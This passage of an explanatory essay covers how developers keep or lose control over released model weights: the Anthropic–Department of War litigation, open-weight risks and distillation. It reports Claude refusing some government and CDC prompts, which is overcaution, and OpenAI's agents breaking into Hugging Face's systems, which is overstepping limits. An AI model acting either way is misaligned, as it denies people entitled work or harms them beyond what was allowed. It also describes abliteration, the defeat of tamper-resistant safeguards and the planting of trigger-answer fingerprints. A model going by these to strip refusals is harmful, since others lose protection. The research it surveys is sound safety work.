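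The bank has physical access to the server. The method makes more sense if the server is in a cloud company's building, where the customer can't open the case and the cloud company has its reputation to protect. For weights on a customer's own premises, the method makes the model harder to keep, especially by accident. That isn't enough reason for a developer to lend a model that would be dangerous to lose.

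### When the borrower fears a recall

A key server is itself a problem for some borrowers. For example, a military command that relies on a model wouldn't want a private company to be able to withhold it during an operation. The US defence department, now called the Department of War, made this argument against Anthropic in 2026.

The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a supporting memo that the company could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

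Anthropic's lawyers answered in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude was running in the department's classified systems, the company had no access to the model, couldn't see how anyone used it and had no technical means of disabling or changing it.

Judge Rita Lin found that the department had offered nothing to rebut this. Her ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the arrangement. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and the model doesn't change after that. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and cloud companies and the department test each new model before the department approves it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

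The department's case changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he left that out and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the department's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access wasn't the department's true concern. Lin counted these shifts against the department. She ruled that it had broken the statute it relied on and had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

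A month later Anthropic lost a parallel case under a different statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-to-one majority that the department had ample support for excluding Claude. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The statute covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation even if the motive is good (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority also thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing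 that Congress aimed the law at sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

There is less evidence of refusals than the majority's wording suggests. Lin's order describes one incident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and the majority relied partly on updates that the company could in theory supply. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC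 v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed about the law and the department's motives much more than about the technology. Between them, the rulings show which kinds of control a supplier keeps over weights on someone else's machines:

| What a borrower might fear | Could Anthropic do it to the deployed model? | What protects the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches the model off | No | Holding the file and any keys, and running the model without a connection to the supplier |
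| The model refuses a task because of its training | Yes, through training before delivery | Testing the model on the borrower's own tasks |
| An update makes the model worse or more restrictive | Only if the borrower installs it | Testing each version and keeping the old one |
| The supplier stops providing new versions | Yes | A second supplier |

A borrower can check most of this before signing, although testing cannot rule out a refusal in a situation nobody thought to test. The borrower should also ask for a contractual right to keep using the current version if the relationship ends.

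Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and weapons were purely contractual for the department's deployment, and the company couldn't see whether the department kept to them. These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they would worry a lender. If Anthropic had believed the department was breaking the restrictions, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but the department could have kept using the model it had. A key server would have let Anthropic recall the model, but it would also have made Michael's original accusation true. No design can protect both sides from this risk, so they have to agree in the contract which of them carries it.

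### Limits built into the weights

A developer that can't take a model back may try to make it safe in other people's hands. Most published models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that each of the 13 published chat models they studied had a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When they suppressed that pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. Hobbyists call the technique "abliteration". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

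Researchers have looked for longer-lasting protections. One approach trains a model while simulating attempts to retrain it for harmful uses, so that such attempts make little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their version withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues soon tested two defences of this type in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat a defence that had looked strong.

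Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

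Training on those 300 million tokens would take an attacker little computing. By the usual rule of thumb, it requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in under nine hours. A well-funded group could train for far longer, but it would also need to collect the right text, which may be harder.

Filtering has two other limits. First, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web or read a textbook regains some of the ability. Second, filtering suits subjects that few legitimate users need. A developer can hardly remove what a model knows about security flaws and leave it able to write secure software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that researchers have yet to solve.

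Marks in the weights instead show who leaked a model. Suppose a developer lends weights to 20 partners. It trains each copy to give a particular nonsensical answer to a different secret question. If a copy turns up on the internet, the developer asks it all 20 questions and sees which one produces the expected answer. A leaker who suspects this can try to erase the mark by training the copy further, so it helps to plant many marks in each copy. Nasery and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), put 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming its performance. A mark gives the developer someone to sue, and partners who know about it may guard their copies better, but it doesn't bring back the leaked file.

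### Learning from a hosted model's answers

Through distillation, a rival can copy part of a hosted model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much more like OpenAI's model than the original LLaMA did. Closing the researchers' OpenAI account afterwards would not have affected Alpaca.

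American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories do this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 16 billion tokens, or about one six-hundredth of the 10 trillion in the earlier training example. Answers on this scale could teach a model particular skills, such as writing code or using tools, for which good examples are scarce and expensive, but they wouldn't replace a laboratory's own basic training.

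The US government made similar accusations in April. On 22 July the director of the White House science office went further, stating that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Outsiders can't check the account records behind these claims. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an older version of the charge by saying that it hadn't deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, although web pages it had collected contained some. China's embassy in London has called a separate American charge, that Chinese models are designed to spread Beijing's narratives, baseless and malicious (reported in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*).

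Distillation isn't wrongful in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* notes that the House committees investigating the matter accept this but object to fraudulent accounts, hidden networks and breaches of the supplier's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect such campaigns, and a House bill would have the government identify the companies responsible and consider sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

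Detection and sanctions may limit the next campaign, but a rival keeps what its model has already learned. If the rival then publishes the model's weights, as Moonshot does, abilities that came from a hosted model end up in a file that nobody can take back.

### Open weights and dependence on a supplier

People often choose open-weight models because nobody can recall them. When the US government had Fable withdrawn in June, Fable's customers lost access within hours, while a company running a published model on its own machines would have been unaffected. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face switched from commercial services to GLM 5.2, a published Chinese model, to analyse the records of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a second benefit of running the model on its own machines: neither the attackers' data nor the stolen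 credentials in it had to leave the company.

The other attractions are price and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that hosted American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it couldn't have done with a model it could only reach over a network.

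The argument against publishing model weights is that the developer loses any later chance to correct a mistake. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out that once the weights are public, the provider can no longer monitor use, block misuse or withdraw access. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't restore those powers.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that removing the models later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their 12 recommendations include banning the models in federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese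 AI models in US systems*.

The companies using the models would have to carry out this recall themselves, since the Chinese developers have no part in it. How long it would take depends on how a company uses the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The defence department allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Airbnb, which told CNBC that it used a limited number of Chinese models through approved American providers, could probably switch quickly. Anysphere would have to retrain its coding model on a different base model. It told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

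For the economy as a whole, "years" is believable, mainly because nobody knows where the models are. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines, as Uren notes. It may also overstate the national share, because people who use such a service are probably looking for a low price. A federal agency can ask its contractors which models they use, but it has no way to find a model running at a small firm.

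It is less clear whether the removal is worth the trouble. Uren finds the report vague about the danger, because its warning that ordinary security tests might miss problems applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files before using them. That seems a sensible precaution with a model from any country. A general ban could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because the weights are freely available online. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who raised this problem with CNBC, suggests using government purchasing rules instead.

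The chairmen also fear long-term dependence on China. Because Kimi's weights are open, Moonshot can't switch off a copy that an American company already has, so in this respect that company is safer than a customer of a hosted model. But models become outdated quickly, and a company that builds on Kimi will want the next version. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. If it imposes them, American users will keep the models they have and gradually fall behind, which gives them time to find another supplier. The American open-weight programme that the chairmen propose would help them find one, and the House Committee on Homeland Security has acknowledged that companies have good reasons to want an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers.

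A developer deciding whether to publish a new model's weights can compromise by offering the model only as a hosted service for the first two or three months. Microsoft's researchers noticed the missing test for WizardLM-2 within about a day. The company discovered the misuse of VibeVoice within 11 days, and Amazon's researchers found Fable's weakness within three. The developer can therefore expect to catch many problems of this kind while it can still withdraw the model. Users give up some privacy and independence, but only during that period.

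Before publishing a model, a developer has to attack it to find out what people could do after removing the safeguards, because a hosted trial doesn't show this. OpenAI did so with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, training a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered copy still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI already offered. That was a good reason to publish, but the result depended on the training methods of 2025, and anyone who kept the weights can try again with better methods.
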